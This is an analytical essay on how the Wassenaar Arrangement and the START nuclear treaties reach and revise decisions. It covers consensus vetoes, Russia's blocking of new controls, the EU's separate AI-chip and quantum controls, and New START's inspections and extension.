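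CoCom's members could also block one another's exports. If France wanted to sell a controlled computer to China, it first needed CoCom's approval, and licensing officials met in Paris every week to rule on such requests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says CoCom had no veto over proposed exports, but that is hard to reconcile with Evans's more detailed account of the licensing meetings.

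Wassenaar's founders started from CoCom's lists and again set up a permanent secretariat, but they replaced the veto with a duty to report and left the decision on each sale to the exporting government. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) requires a government that licenses the sale of a sensitive item to tell the other members within 60 days if one of them has refused an essentially identical sale in the previous three years.

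The members also gave up CoCom's common target, the communist states. Wassenaar's founding document rules out directing the arrangement against any state or group of states. Its stated purpose is to prevent build-ups of arms that could destabilise a region, and members can disagree about which build-ups would do that. They have not agreed on the status of the dual-use list either. Evans found that Russia and Ukraine regarded it as a reference list rather than a list of items they had to control.

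Russia's admission was part of this change of purpose. At a summit in Vancouver in April 1993, the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the global high-technology market, and CoCom's restrictions were an obvious one. CoCom's members decided in November to close it, and Russia joined the talks on a successor in September 1995. Some also hoped that membership would make Russia more careful about arming unstable regions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation judges that membership made Russian exports somewhat more transparent but did not bring the expected improvement in behaviour.

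It made sense to include a major arms exporter in an arrangement meant to restrain arms sales worldwide, but the consensus rule gave that former target of the controls a veto over every later change to them. Agreement was hard to reach from the start. Members could not settle every issue at the first plenary, in April 1996, and suspended it until July. The official history does not name the states that held out.

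### The intrusion-software controls

In December 2013 the plenary added surveillance technology to the dual-use list, after reports that authoritarian governments were using commercial spyware against dissidents. One of the new controls concerned "intrusion software", which the members defined as software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections, and that either extracts data or alters the way a program runs so that it follows outside instructions. The members controlled the systems and programs used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology needed to develop it, but not the intrusion software itself.

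Security researchers objected that this also described their own work. To prove that a program has a flaw, a researcher often writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program follow outside instructions, and then explains the exploit to the program's maker. If the maker is abroad, the explanation could count as an export of technology for developing intrusion software, and the researcher would need a licence to give it. Firms that break into their clients' networks to test them had the same problem with their tools. The lists exempt published information, but this does not help a researcher who wants to warn the maker privately before criminals learn of the flaw.

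In the United States, many of these objections came only after BIS proposed a rule to implement the controls. It did so on 20 May 2015, more than 17 months after the plenary. The Wassenaar Arrangement keeps its deliberations confidential, and outside experts can attend only as members of a government's delegation. Many of the people best placed to notice the problem therefore first saw the text after the members had agreed on it.

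BIS did not put its draft into force, and in March 2016 the US government accepted that the members would have to renegotiate the text. By then EU countries had already put the 2013 wording into law, and changing it required every member's consent. At the December 2016 plenary the members did not agree to the main changes the United States wanted. A year later they agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also narrowed the control on tools, so that it referred to the "command and control" of intrusion software rather than to operating or communicating with it.

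The correction came four years after the mistake, but the need for consensus explains only part of the delay. The United States did not ask for a renegotiation during the first 27 months. Agreeing on the new text took another 21 months, 12 of them because the 2016 attempt failed. A majority vote would have avoided that year's delay only if most members already supported the American position in 2016, which is unknown because the record is confidential. American exporters waited much longer for their own government, because BIS did not issue a rule on these items until October 2021.

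In 2013, all 41 members accepted the text that later caused trouble, and the United States, not Russia, wanted to reopen it. The consensus rule did not prevent the mistake, because no delegation objected, and it then made the mistake harder to remove.

Members can give a doubtful entry an expiry date by attaching a "validity note". Evans reports that they have done this when they needed new wording immediately but had no time to study its effects. Three entries had such notes in 2012, including one on equipment for intercepting mobile communications. When an entry is due to expire, the members who want to keep it, rather than those who want to change it, have to find a consensus.

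### Lists that other countries copy

The main defence of this slow procedure is that it produces lists that non-members are willing to use. Griffiths reported in 2020 that a growing number of non-members were applying the updated lists in their national controls, and CSIS names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel among the places with similar controls. SIPRI notes that when the European Union, the United States and others help non-members build export control systems, the non-members usually adopt a version of an existing common list, such as the EU's, which incorporates Wassenaar's entries.

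The procedure probably helps. Under the members' drafting guidelines, controls should be based on measurable characteristics that industry already uses, and should avoid depending on what a buyer intends to do with an item. Delegates from rival states then test the wording for months, and an official in a country with no part in the talks can apply the result. The consent of Russia, India and Turkey also makes the lists harder to dismiss as a Western embargo.

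It is less clear that the veto makes the lists precise or leads non-members to copy them. The precision comes from the experts, and a body that made decisions by vote could employ the same experts. Non-members also have other motives for copying the lists. According to the WTO, a country that hopes to join has to show that it already uses them as a reference. Adopting a list is also much easier than enforcing it. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight.

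The defence is strongest for technologies that change slowly. Machine tools have been under export control for more than 60 years, and a country loses little by waiting two years for a well-drafted machine-tool entry that many others will copy. For computers in the 1990s, a two-year wait could leave every country that copied the list with a threshold that ordinary commercial computers had already passed.

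## What has been blocked at Wassenaar since 2022, and what did members do instead?

Since Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Wassenaar's members have agreed on changes to the control lists every year, but they have not agreed to add several of the technologies that the United States and its allies most wanted to control. Many members have adopted controls on those technologies outside the consensus procedure.

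### What Russia blocked, and who says so

Wassenaar publishes no record of who objected to which proposal, so the reports of Russian vetoes are only as good as their sources.

Russia "reportedly" blocked US proposals to control certain quantum technologies, according to Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*, a review of 2023 for SIPRI. They cite a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary in charge of export controls. Estevez was in a good position to know, but he was also speaking for the government whose proposals had failed.

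For chipmaking equipment, the evidence from 2023 is only a forecast that Russia might use its veto. In March of that year, the Dutch trade minister announced national controls on advanced chipmaking machines. The Netherlands planned to propose them at Wassenaar too, but the minister thought consensus was unlikely because Russia might block them. By 2025, researchers at the European Parliament were treating the veto as a fact. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), they presented a new EU list, covering quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced chips, as a way to control technologies that Russia had blocked.

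The European Commission, which wrote that list, is more cautious. Its memorandum attached to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025) refers to commitments that EU states have made as members of Wassenaar but that Wassenaar has not yet added to its own list. That is consistent with a Russian veto of all three technologies, but also with a proposal that its sponsors never pressed to a decision because they expected to lose.

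It is fairly certain that Russia has vetoed some additions to the control lists. The Commission blames Russia's behaviour for the small number of changes that the export control groups made in 2024, and the edition of SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* covering 2025 says several additions failed because of a Russian veto. The evidence that Russia blocked any particular item is weaker, and it is weakest for advanced chips.

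Montenegro also accuses Russia of keeping out new members. It began trying to join about ten years ago, and its government writes that it has met all the conditions and that Russia "has been obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time", according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), which republished a report by Radio Free Europe. The Russian embassy did not answer Radio Free Europe's questions. Wassenaar membership is also one of the tasks the EU has set Montenegro for joining the Union. Albania is waiting as well, and the Commission says that one member, which it does not name, has blocked Albania's entry. Russia may not be the only reason that Wassenaar has stopped growing, since the members admitted nobody in the four years between India's entry and the invasion.

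### What still passed

Wassenaar members agreed to new controls in both 2022 and 2023, according to the plenary chair's annual summaries, and all of them needed Russia's consent. The law firm Akin therefore overstates the case when it writes in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* that Russia has "consistently vetoed additions" since the invasion.

| Plenary | New controls | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
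| 2022 | Supersonic flight technology; rim-driven motors for submarines | Updates on high-performance computers, lasers, grenades and satellite-navigation jammers |
| 2023 | Equipment for making certain electronic components | Updates on high-performance electronics; clarifications on sonar, encryption and rocket propulsion |
| 2025 | None named | Updates on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites; removal of some temperature sensors and of underwater vision and light systems |

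The 2022 plenary offers the best evidence that Russia was not simply blocking everything. Three existing controls, on sub-orbital craft, technology for lawful interception and tools for extracting data from seized devices, had validity notes with expiry dates, and Russia could have let all three lapse. Instead, the members confirmed them, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). They also removed the validity notes, according to Brockmann's review of 2022 for SIPRI, *The multilateral export control regimes*.

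Governments also kept making proposals. Brockmann counts 105 in 2022, slightly more than the 102 in 2019. The share that succeeded would be the most direct measure of gridlock. It was reported as 52% for 2019, but no comparable figure has been published for the years after the invasion. The United States revised 14 entries on its own list to carry out the 2022 decisions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Dual-Use Export Controls Updated*. This gives a rough indication of how much passed, but one entry can absorb several proposals, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

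The changes that members agree on seem to have shifted from adding controls toward relaxing them. The 2023 statement began its account of the lists with new controls (Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023)), while the 2025 statement mentions none. Many of the export control groups' latest decisions, which the EU copied into its law in November 2026, relaxed existing controls (National Law Review 2026). For one common class of industrial laser, for example, the general power threshold rose from one kilowatt to two. Few members have a reason to oppose such changes, which keep the lists in line with the market. It is much harder to agree on new restrictions on technology that a member wants to buy.

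Some of this difficulty has nothing to do with the war. In December 2021, less than three months before the invasion, Russia accepted controls on software for designing the newest type of transistor and on two semiconductor materials, gallium oxide and diamond. But members had also been discussing quantum technologies and additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing, and Brockmann judged at the end of 2022 that controls on these would probably need more time whatever the geopolitical situation. When a technology is young, it is hard to write controls that won't soon be obsolete.

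Russia caused more disruption in the other groups it belongs to, which control missile and nuclear technology, than at Wassenaar. Brockmann and Héau found that it prevented those groups from agreeing on future chairs and public statements. Wassenaar's annual statement has continued to appear because it comes from the chair alone and needs no consensus. The members also agreed on India, Italy, Japan and South Korea as successive chairs. Their next plenary, planned for December 2026, will mark the arrangement's 30th anniversary.

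### Russia's reasons

Most accounts of Russia's position are second-hand. CSIS, quoting someone it does not name, writes that Russia sees membership as a way to keep its international status, to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it", and to veto proposals that could "harm its economic or security interests".

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Wassenaar Arrangement Plenary* (2004) described the arrangement's aim much as its founding document does. In January 2025 the ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called new US limits on AI chip exports protectionist and part of a policy of containing China, according to Xinhua's *Russia slams US restrictions on AI chip exports as 'protectionist'* (2025). She was talking about a US rule, but her objection would apply equally to a common Wassenaar list that included the same chips.

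Russia has another reason to object to new controls. The EU bans the sale to Russia of everything on its dual-use list, with some exceptions, and it regularly copies Wassenaar's decisions into that list. When Russia accepts a new Wassenaar control, such as one on a quantum computer or a motor, it therefore helps extend the EU's embargo against itself. Russia can argue that other members are using the lists against it, contrary to the founding document. The embargo cannot be the whole explanation, because the controls that Russia accepted in 2022 and 2023 also extended it.

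Russia breaks no rule by objecting, whatever its reasons. Aleksandar Radić, a military analyst, told Radio Free Europe that blocking Montenegro was not correct behaviour but that members were entitled to do it. At least one member used the same right in 2016 to hold up the American rewrite of the intrusion-software controls.

### Why the other members cannot expel Russia

In early 2024 American and European officials began to discuss a "Wassenaar minus one", meaning the arrangement without Russia. Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member, and members could create one only by consensus, so Russia would have to approve it. CSIS expects that Russia would neither do so nor leave voluntarily.

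The other 41 could leave and found a new body, much as the members of CoCom closed that committee and set up Wassenaar. Their commitments are only political, so no treaty would prevent this. But CSIS sees practical obstacles. Many countries' laws depend on the Wassenaar lists. European governments fear that a new group would openly target China and damage their trade with it. Some members might also refuse to follow, leaving a "Wassenaar minus several".

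Industry was also divided. VDMA, an association of more than 3,600 engineering companies, wanted governments to apply the controls they had discussed at Wassenaar even if Russia vetoed them. Two Swedish industry associations wanted the EU to set up its own export control regime.

### Controls outside the consensus

Governments wrote the blocked controls into their own laws. They did not need anyone's permission, because Wassenaar does not prevent a member from controlling more than the common lists require. In 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, the United States and Japan introduced controls that covered quantum computing and semiconductors, and the Netherlands extended its controls on chipmaking equipment.

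Much of the drafting had already happened at Wassenaar. SIPRI notes that members had proposed and discussed these items there before governments adopted controls on them separately. Russia could block the members from adopting a text jointly, but each government could still use that text in its own national controls.

On 6 September 2024 the United States gave other countries a reason to adopt its controls by creating a licence exception. It lets exporters send certain emerging technologies without an individual licence to countries that have equivalent controls on them. The exception covered 24 technologies. Nine European countries, Japan and Australia had by then introduced or announced similar controls, though not every country qualified for every technology. Governments that match the American controls get easier access to American goods, while Wassenaar offers no comparable reward for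 adopting a control.

The EU had a legal problem that individual governments did not. Its dual-use regulation lets the Commission update the common list only in line with commitments that EU member states have accepted as members of the international export control groups. If Russia blocked a decision at Wassenaar, the Commission seemed to have nothing to implement. In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed using its existing powers once the member states had confirmed their commitments. In May, EU ministers asked for work on a new law that would let member states adopt controls even if Russia had blocked them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

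In the end, the Commission acted without a new law. On 23 May 2025, EU member states informed it that they had all accepted, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", commitments to control additional items (European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025)). The Commission treated this declaration as sufficient, although Wassenaar had adopted none of the controls.

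The argument is defensible because the regulation refers to what states accept as members of a group, not what the group decides, but it relies heavily on one phrase. The Commission concedes that, except for surveillance technology, it has no power to set EU-wide controls independently of the international groups. Cyprus belongs to the EU but not to Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted anything as a Wassenaar member.

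The Commission put the new items in a separate "500 series" so that exporters can tell them apart from internationally agreed entries. Quantum computers, for example, are entry 4A506. According to Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*, the *Financial Times* called this the first time since the invasion that the Commission had acted without international consensus. A month later, the United Kingdom added similar entries (Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025)).

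The spread of these controls gives a rough estimate of how many members supported a Wassenaar control on quantum computers. At least 30 of the 42 members now control them in some form, including the 26 that belong to the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. A two-thirds vote would have required 28. The estimate is rough because the national texts differ, and a government that controlled quantum computers in 2025 might not have voted for the proposal that failed two years earlier. It is still good evidence of gridlock on this item, because a clear majority wanted a control that the body could not adopt.

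All 27 EU states had to accept the new commitments, so the EU still relied on consensus rather than a vote. They were able to agree because none of them shared Russia's aims.

### The threshold for AI chips

The EU's controls on AI chips show how quickly the smaller group can revise a rule. The EU's 2025 list covered chips with a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more, a measure of peak computing power.

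A limit on single chips has the same weakness as the old limits on single computers, since buyers can link weaker ones together. In 2026 the EU extended the control to some chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 but below 6,000. A chip in this band needs a licence if its maker designed it for data centres and its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the chip's TPP divided by the area of its advanced logic silicon in square millimetres:

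performance density = TPP / area

A chip with a TPP of 1,600 reaches the limit if that area is no more than about 270 square millimetres, since 1,600 / 270 is roughly 5.92. The two thresholds would apply to four imaginary data-centre chips as follows.

| TPP | Area (mm²) | Performance density | Controlled under the 2025 threshold? | Controlled under the 2026 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 800 | 10.0 | Yes | Yes |
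| 4,800 | 800 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| 4,800 | 1,000 | 4.8 | No | No |
| 1,500 | 200 | 7.5 | No | No |

The second and third chips are equally powerful, but only the second needs a licence, because it achieves the same performance with less silicon. The second chip would not need a licence if its maker had designed it for a purpose other than data centres. The control therefore depends partly on intended use, which Wassenaar's drafting guidelines are meant to avoid.

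Both versions went through the same steps.

| Step | First threshold | New band |
|---|---|---|
| EU states inform the Commission of their commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Commission adopts the list | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| EU publishes the list | 14 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| Controls take effect | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |

The first threshold took just under six months to go from commitment to legal force, and the new chip band took a little over seven. About two of those months were a waiting period in which the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, could object. The changes that Wassenaar's members agreed by consensus in December 2025 entered EU law on the same day as the new chip band, more than eleven months after the plenary.

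These figures make the workaround look faster than it was, because they leave out the time EU states spent agreeing among themselves. Counted from the January 2024 white paper, the first threshold took almost 22 months, about as long as an American proposal takes at Wassenaar if it succeeds in its first year. The gain in speed came afterwards, when the EU revised its new rule within a year. The EU also narrowed its general entry on computer technology. The 2026 list still covers quantum computers, but that entry no longer covers the technology for developing or making them. By comparison, Wassenaar needed four years to correct its intrusion-software controls.

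The EU's 500 series began as a workaround for a few blocked technologies, but it is becoming a second procedure alongside Wassenaar's. The EU has begun to use it for less prominent technologies too, and in 2026 added equipment for making silicon carbide fibres, certain rotary encoders and know-how for gas turbine compressors. Wassenaar's members agreed on some changes to controls on ceramic composites in 2025, while the EU's states controlled a further type on their own.

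### What the workaround costs

The most immediate drawback is that exporters have to follow several lists instead of one. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names seven EU countries that adopted national lists of emerging technologies. These lists may differ in wording, legal form and coverage. More than half of EU member states have some controls beyond the common list, and the Commission warned of an "incoherent patchwork". Goods move freely inside the EU, so a trader could buy a machine in a country that controls its export, ship it to one that does not, and export it from there.

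The 500 series reduces this problem inside the EU for the items it covers, but it cannot do so between the EU and the United States, Japan or Canada, whose governments write their own rules and change them on their own schedules. Norway, outside the EU, was expected to copy the 2026 list afterwards (Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026)). Large exporters can probably manage several sets of rules, but CSIS reports that the American Chamber of Commerce in the EU was worried about smaller companies.

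Acting outside the group also exposes a small country to pressure from a large one. The Dutch company ASML is the world's leading maker of lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. The Netherlands had worked with the United States to restrict sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China. In October 2023 the United States extended its own controls to two older generations of machines that only ASML makes. The Netherlands could have vetoed a common control on these machines at Wassenaar, where decisions require consensus, but it had no veto over an American rule that applied to its exports.

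Members also learn less about one another's sales, because Wassenaar's reporting duties apply only to items on its lists. Suppose France blocks the sale of a quantum computer to a foreign buyer, and another member outside the EU then approves an identical sale. Since quantum computers are not on the common list, the second government has no duty under Wassenaar to tell France. Governments that cooperate closely may tell each other anyway, but the others are left out. One of the main reasons for having the arrangement was to exchange such information with states outside one's own alliance.

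The loss of coverage depends on how many countries can make the technology. If only one company makes a machine, its government can control the world supply alone, and a Russian veto has little practical effect. If a dozen countries can make the product, a control by the United States and its allies may only move sales to other suppliers. Other countries may also be less willing to copy the new controls than they were Wassenaar's. China and several developing countries already complain at the United Nations that the export control groups restrict peaceful trade, and that charge is harder to answer when neither Russia nor India has agreed to the controls.

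## How did the START treaties reach and revise decisions?

Between 1991 and 2010 the United States signed four treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the first with the Soviet Union and the others with Russia. The two governments negotiated each treaty, and their legislatures then had to approve it. Under START I and New START, a small commission settled the details afterwards.

| Treaty | Warheads allowed on each side | Missiles and bombers allowed | Checks | In force |
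|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I (1991) | 6,000 | 1,600 | Inspections, monitors at missile plants, flight-test data | 1994 to December 2009 |
| START II (1993) | About 3,000 | No land-based missiles with several warheads | Never began | Never |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | 1,700 to 2,200 | No limit | Nothing new | 2003 to February 2011 |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed | 700 deployed, 800 launchers and bombers in all | Inspections, data exchanges, notifications | February 2011 to February 2026 |

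### From START I to the Moscow Treaty

The negotiators of START I did most of their work in the 1980s, when each side expected the other to look for loopholes, so they set sublimits within the overall limit of 6,000 warheads. No more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, and no more than 1,100 on mobile land-based ones. The United States had first wanted to ban mobile missiles because it could not reliably find them. The Soviet Union refused, and the two sides compromised on the cap, with extra checks. American monitors watched the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk, and one recalled that months could go by without a missile to inspect.

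The parties to START I calculated warhead totals by counting launchers and multiplying by an agreed number for each type of missile or bomber, rather than counting warheads directly. The treaty ran for 15 years. Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2026) credits it with removing about 80% of the strategic nuclear weapons existing at the time, which seems too high for one treaty. Each side had more than 10,000 warheads on its long-range forces before START I, and the Congressional Research Service reaches a fall of more than 80% only by including the cuts under New START.

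START II would have gone further by banning land-based missiles with several warheads. Such missiles are tempting targets because one strike on a silo can destroy several warheads, which gives their owner a reason to launch them early in a crisis. The treaty never took effect because the two countries' legislatures did not approve the same text.

The Moscow Treaty, also called SORT, was much looser. It had no definitions or counting rules, so each government decided for itself what counted as a deployed warhead. The United States included bombs and missiles stored near its bombers, while Russia left out its bomber weapons. The parties had to report their totals only once, on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to end, and New START replaced it before then. The Moscow Treaty relied on START I's inspections, which ended when START I expired in December 2009.

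### New START's limits and inspections

From February 2018, seven years after it took effect, New START capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. A missile counted as deployed when it was in an operational launcher. The treaty also capped missile launchers and heavy bombers, deployed or not, at 800. The presidents had planned only the first two limits. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the negotiators added the third to restrict how many empty silos, empty submarine tubes and spare bombers a side could quickly bring back into use.

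The American figures for 1 March 2021 show how the counting worked.

| US weapon | Deployed missiles or bombers | Warheads counted |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III, land-based missile | 399 | 399 |
| Trident II, submarine missile | 206 | 912 |
| B-52 bomber | 35 | 35 |
| B-2 bomber | 11 | 11 |
| Total | 651 | 1,357 |
| Treaty limit | 700 | 1,550 |

For missiles, the parties now counted the warheads actually on board. Bombers carry no nuclear weapons from day to day, so under the same rule they would all have counted as zero. The parties agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although an American bomber equipped for cruise missiles could carry up to 20 of them. The real limit was therefore somewhat higher than 1,550 warheads.

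Under New START, each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons. On arrival, the inspectors received a list of the number of warheads on each missile at the base. They then picked one missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover as long as the number remained visible. The other eight were Type Two inspections, of stored, converted or eliminated weapons. START I had allowed 28 short-notice inspections, but a Type One inspection combined two of the older kinds, so New START's 18 covered roughly as much.

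If one side had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, and the other side checked ten missiles at random in a year, the inspectors would have a 65% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.9^10). If only one missile in a hundred had extra warheads, the chance would fall to about 10%. The inspections were thus good at deterring large-scale cheating but weak at deterring small excesses, which also mattered less militarily.

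Each side used all 18 of its yearly inspections in each of the first nine years and made two more in early 2020 before the pandemic stopped them, for a combined total of 328. By April 2020 the two sides had also exchanged 19,852 notifications about where their weapons were and what was happening to them, about six a day since the treaty began. Every six months they updated a full database of their forces.

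The evidence that the limits themselves reduced arsenals is mixed. Russia had 1,537 deployed warheads when the treaty began in February 2011, already below the ceiling, and critics in the United States argued that Russia would have shrunk its forces anyway. But the Russian total rose to 1,796 by September 2016, as new missiles with several warheads entered service, then fell to 1,444 by the deadline in February 2018. That fall of 352 warheads in 17 months suggests that the ceiling constrained Russia at that point. The United States cut its deployed warheads from 1,800 to 1,350 over the seven years.

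### Changing the treaty

New START could change or end in four ways, each of which needed the consent of different people.

| Step | Whose consent it needed |
|---|---|
| Technical change to the Protocol | The two delegations in the BCC |
| Extension by up to five years | Both governments and, in Russia, parliament |
| Amendment | Both governments, two-thirds of the US Senate and Russia's parliament |
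| Withdrawal | The departing government alone |

The Protocol, the long second part of the treaty, contained the definitions and procedures. Under Article XV, the BCC could agree on changes to the Protocol that did "not affect substantive rights or obligations", according to the treaty text in "The World and Japan" Database.

 

The published agreements show how small these changes were. The first, the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012), set out how each side would demonstrate the equipment for playing back flight-test data. Seven more followed by the end of 2017. One let inspectors check that the cover hiding a Trident missile's warheads sat as it had in an earlier demonstration. The average of two measurements had to be within three centimetres of a benchmark. Another replaced a single sentence of the Protocol to move the date of an annual discussion. Almost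 all took effect on the day the two commissioners signed them, with no vote in either legislature.

START I's commission had worked in the same way. Its first agreement, in October 1992, gave all five parties the right to attend the commission's special sessions, according to the United States Department of State's *Annex 1 to the JCIC Protocol*.

Larger changes, such as a lower warhead ceiling, needed a formal amendment, ratified in the same way as the original treaty. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation's *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a State Department fact sheet, explains that this requirement protected the Senate's constitutional role. Without it, a president could have used the commission to rewrite a treaty after the Senate had approved it.

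The negotiators removed the veto on some questions. A party could choose its own method of disabling a missile silo, and the other party could ask for a demonstration but could not reject the method. This prevented deadlock over individual silos, but it left complaints without a remedy. Russia objected that it could not verify that the United States had permanently converted some submarine launchers and B-52 bombers. The United States insisted that its procedures were sufficient, and the two sides had not settled the dispute when they extended the treaty in 2021.

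Leaving the treaty was simpler than amending it. A party could withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It had to describe the events, but the other side had no right to dispute them. When Russia signed, it warned that it would count a threatening growth in American missile defences as such an event. This declaration did not bind the United States, which went on developing its defences.

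### Avangard and the weapons outside the treaty

New START let both sides modernise their forces, so its negotiators had to expect weapons that did not yet exist. Avangard, a Russian glide vehicle, is a useful test case. A long-range missile launches it, and it then manoeuvres towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound, making it hard for missile defences to intercept.

Avangard was new, but it fitted the existing rules fairly well, and neither side needed an amendment. The missile underneath it is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), so a deployed one counted towards the limit of 700, and its launcher towards the limit of 800. The treaty counted each "reentry vehicle" on a deployed missile as a warhead. The American analysis describes a reentry vehicle as the part that can survive re-entry through the dense atmosphere and is designed to deliver a weapon to a target.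 By that description, a missile with one Avangard would count as one warhead towards the limit of 1,550. Each party also had to exhibit new types of weapon to the other, and Russia exhibited Avangard.

In March 2018 President Putin announced other weapons that were harder to classify under the treaty, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a nuclear-armed underwater drone and a hypersonic missile launched from an aircraft. The Congressional Research Service judged that these might fall outside the treaty's definitions, which covered ICBMs, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. A drone that could carry a nuclear weapon across an ocean might therefore not have counted toward the treaty's limits.

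The treaty let the United States raise a "new kind" of weapon in the BCC, but Russia did not have to agree to count it. Even if Russia had agreed, it is unclear how much the BCC could have done. According to the State Department's fact sheet, the BCC could resolve whether the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon but could not change substantive obligations. Counting underwater drones toward the ceilings would arguably have changed those obligations, and opponents in the Senate could have demanded a vote.

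The same rule protected the United States, which was considering long-range weapons with conventional warheads. Under Russia's ratification law, the two sides should agree on how to count any new kind of weapon before either deployed it. The United States believed it could deploy first and finish the discussion later. Each government therefore had an interest in limiting the other's veto over its new weapons.

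Wasil and colleagues write that New START struggled with hypersonic weapons. It did struggle with some of them, because the negotiators had defined weapons mainly by how they were launched, not because of the weapons' speed. As a result, the treaty covered new payloads on familiar missiles better than new ways of reaching a target.

### How the legislatures blocked START II

The earlier point that two parties cannot be gridlocked assumes that each state is a single decision-maker. But a START treaty such as START II needed the consent of two presidents, both houses of Russia's parliament and two-thirds of the US Senate. With all 100 senators voting, 34 could block it even if everyone else in both governments was in favour.

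The U.S. and Russian presidents signed START II in 1993, and the U.S. Senate approved it in January 1996. The Duma, the lower house of Russia's parliament, did not vote until 2000. By then the two governments had negotiated an additional protocol, which also needed ratification. The Senate never voted on the treaty with this protocol. The two legislatures therefore approved different packages, although Good Authority describes START II as ratified by both countries.

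START II ended because of another treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which had restricted each side's defences against long-range missiles. When the United States withdrew from it in 2002, Russia declared START II void. A missile with many warheads is a cheap way to overwhelm a defence, and START II would have taken away Russia's land-based missiles of this kind just as the United States freed itself to build larger defences. Good Authority also mentions Russian anger at NATO's expansion.

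START II was probably already failing when the American withdrawal ended it. Nine years had passed since the signing, and for about two of them the Senate had not voted on the revised package. The delay did much of the damage because it allowed the strategic situation to change before either side was bound.

### Why New START was faster

Presidents Obama and Medvedev set out their goals for a new treaty in April 2009. By July they had agreed on a range of 500 to 1,100 missiles and bombers and 1,500 to 1,675 warheads, and they signed the treaty in April 2010. Twelve months is quick for a treaty with such detailed rules, and it helped that the negotiators could adapt START I, which both sides had applied for 15 years. Inspections during those years had also made the United States confident that it knew how many mobile missiles Russia had, so it dropped the special limits on them that Russia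 disliked.

The presidents also kept the hardest subjects out of the talks by agreeing at the start to deal only with strategic offensive weapons. This excluded missile defences, short-range nuclear weapons and warheads in storage. Some disputes over missile defence came up anyway, and the negotiators settled one with a trade. Russia accepted that five American silos already converted for defensive missiles would not count, and the United States promised to convert no more. The United States gave up little, because its officials said building new silos would be cheaper than converting old ones.

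Even so, the talks ran four months past START I's expiry, and there were no treaty inspections for more than a year. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told Congress in June 2010 that without the new treaty the United States would have no limits on Russia and no insight into what it was doing (Liang and Kimball, 2026, *New START on the Brink*).

Ratification took another ten months, almost as long as the negotiation. A group of senators led by Jon Kyl demanded more money for American nuclear weapons. The administration had already presented a ten-year plan worth $180 billion, and in November it increased the plan's funding for warheads and the facilities that maintain them. The Senate approved the treaty in December by 71 votes to 26, only four more than the 67 needed if all senators had voted. Kyl still voted against it. The added funding may have won over other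 senators, but Kyl's vote shows that those who hold a veto can obtain concessions without promising to support the treaty.

The supporters also had to stop the Senate from changing the text. Any amendment would have needed Russia's approval and might have reopened the whole negotiation, so they put the senators' concerns into the resolution of approval, which bound only the United States. Medvedev wanted the two legislatures to vote at about the same time, to avoid a repeat of START II. The Duma passed the treaty by 350 votes to 96 on 25 January 2011, the upper house passed it a day later, and the treaty took effect on 5 February.

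### The extension of 2021

New START's initial ten-year term was due to end on 5 February 2021. In the failed talks of 2020, the Trump administration demanded a freeze on all Russian nuclear warheads in return for an extension. The Biden administration dropped this condition and completed the extension in two weeks.

| Date in 2021 | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 January | The United States announces that it wants the full five years |
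| 26 January | The two governments agree in diplomatic notes |
| 27 January | Russia's parliament approves the extension |
| 29 January | President Putin signs the law |
| 3 February | A second exchange of notes completes the extension |

The Senate did not vote on the extension, because it had approved the extension clause with the rest of the treaty in 2010. This removed the most difficult domestic veto. The Trump administration could have used the same clause, but the talks of 2020 failed. The extension succeeded later because both governments then wanted one without conditions.

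One side often wanted a larger change and did not get it. In 2013 Putin rebuffed Obama's proposal to cut deployed warheads by up to another third. The United States also wanted limits on Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, and Russia wanted limits on American missile defences, but neither succeeded.

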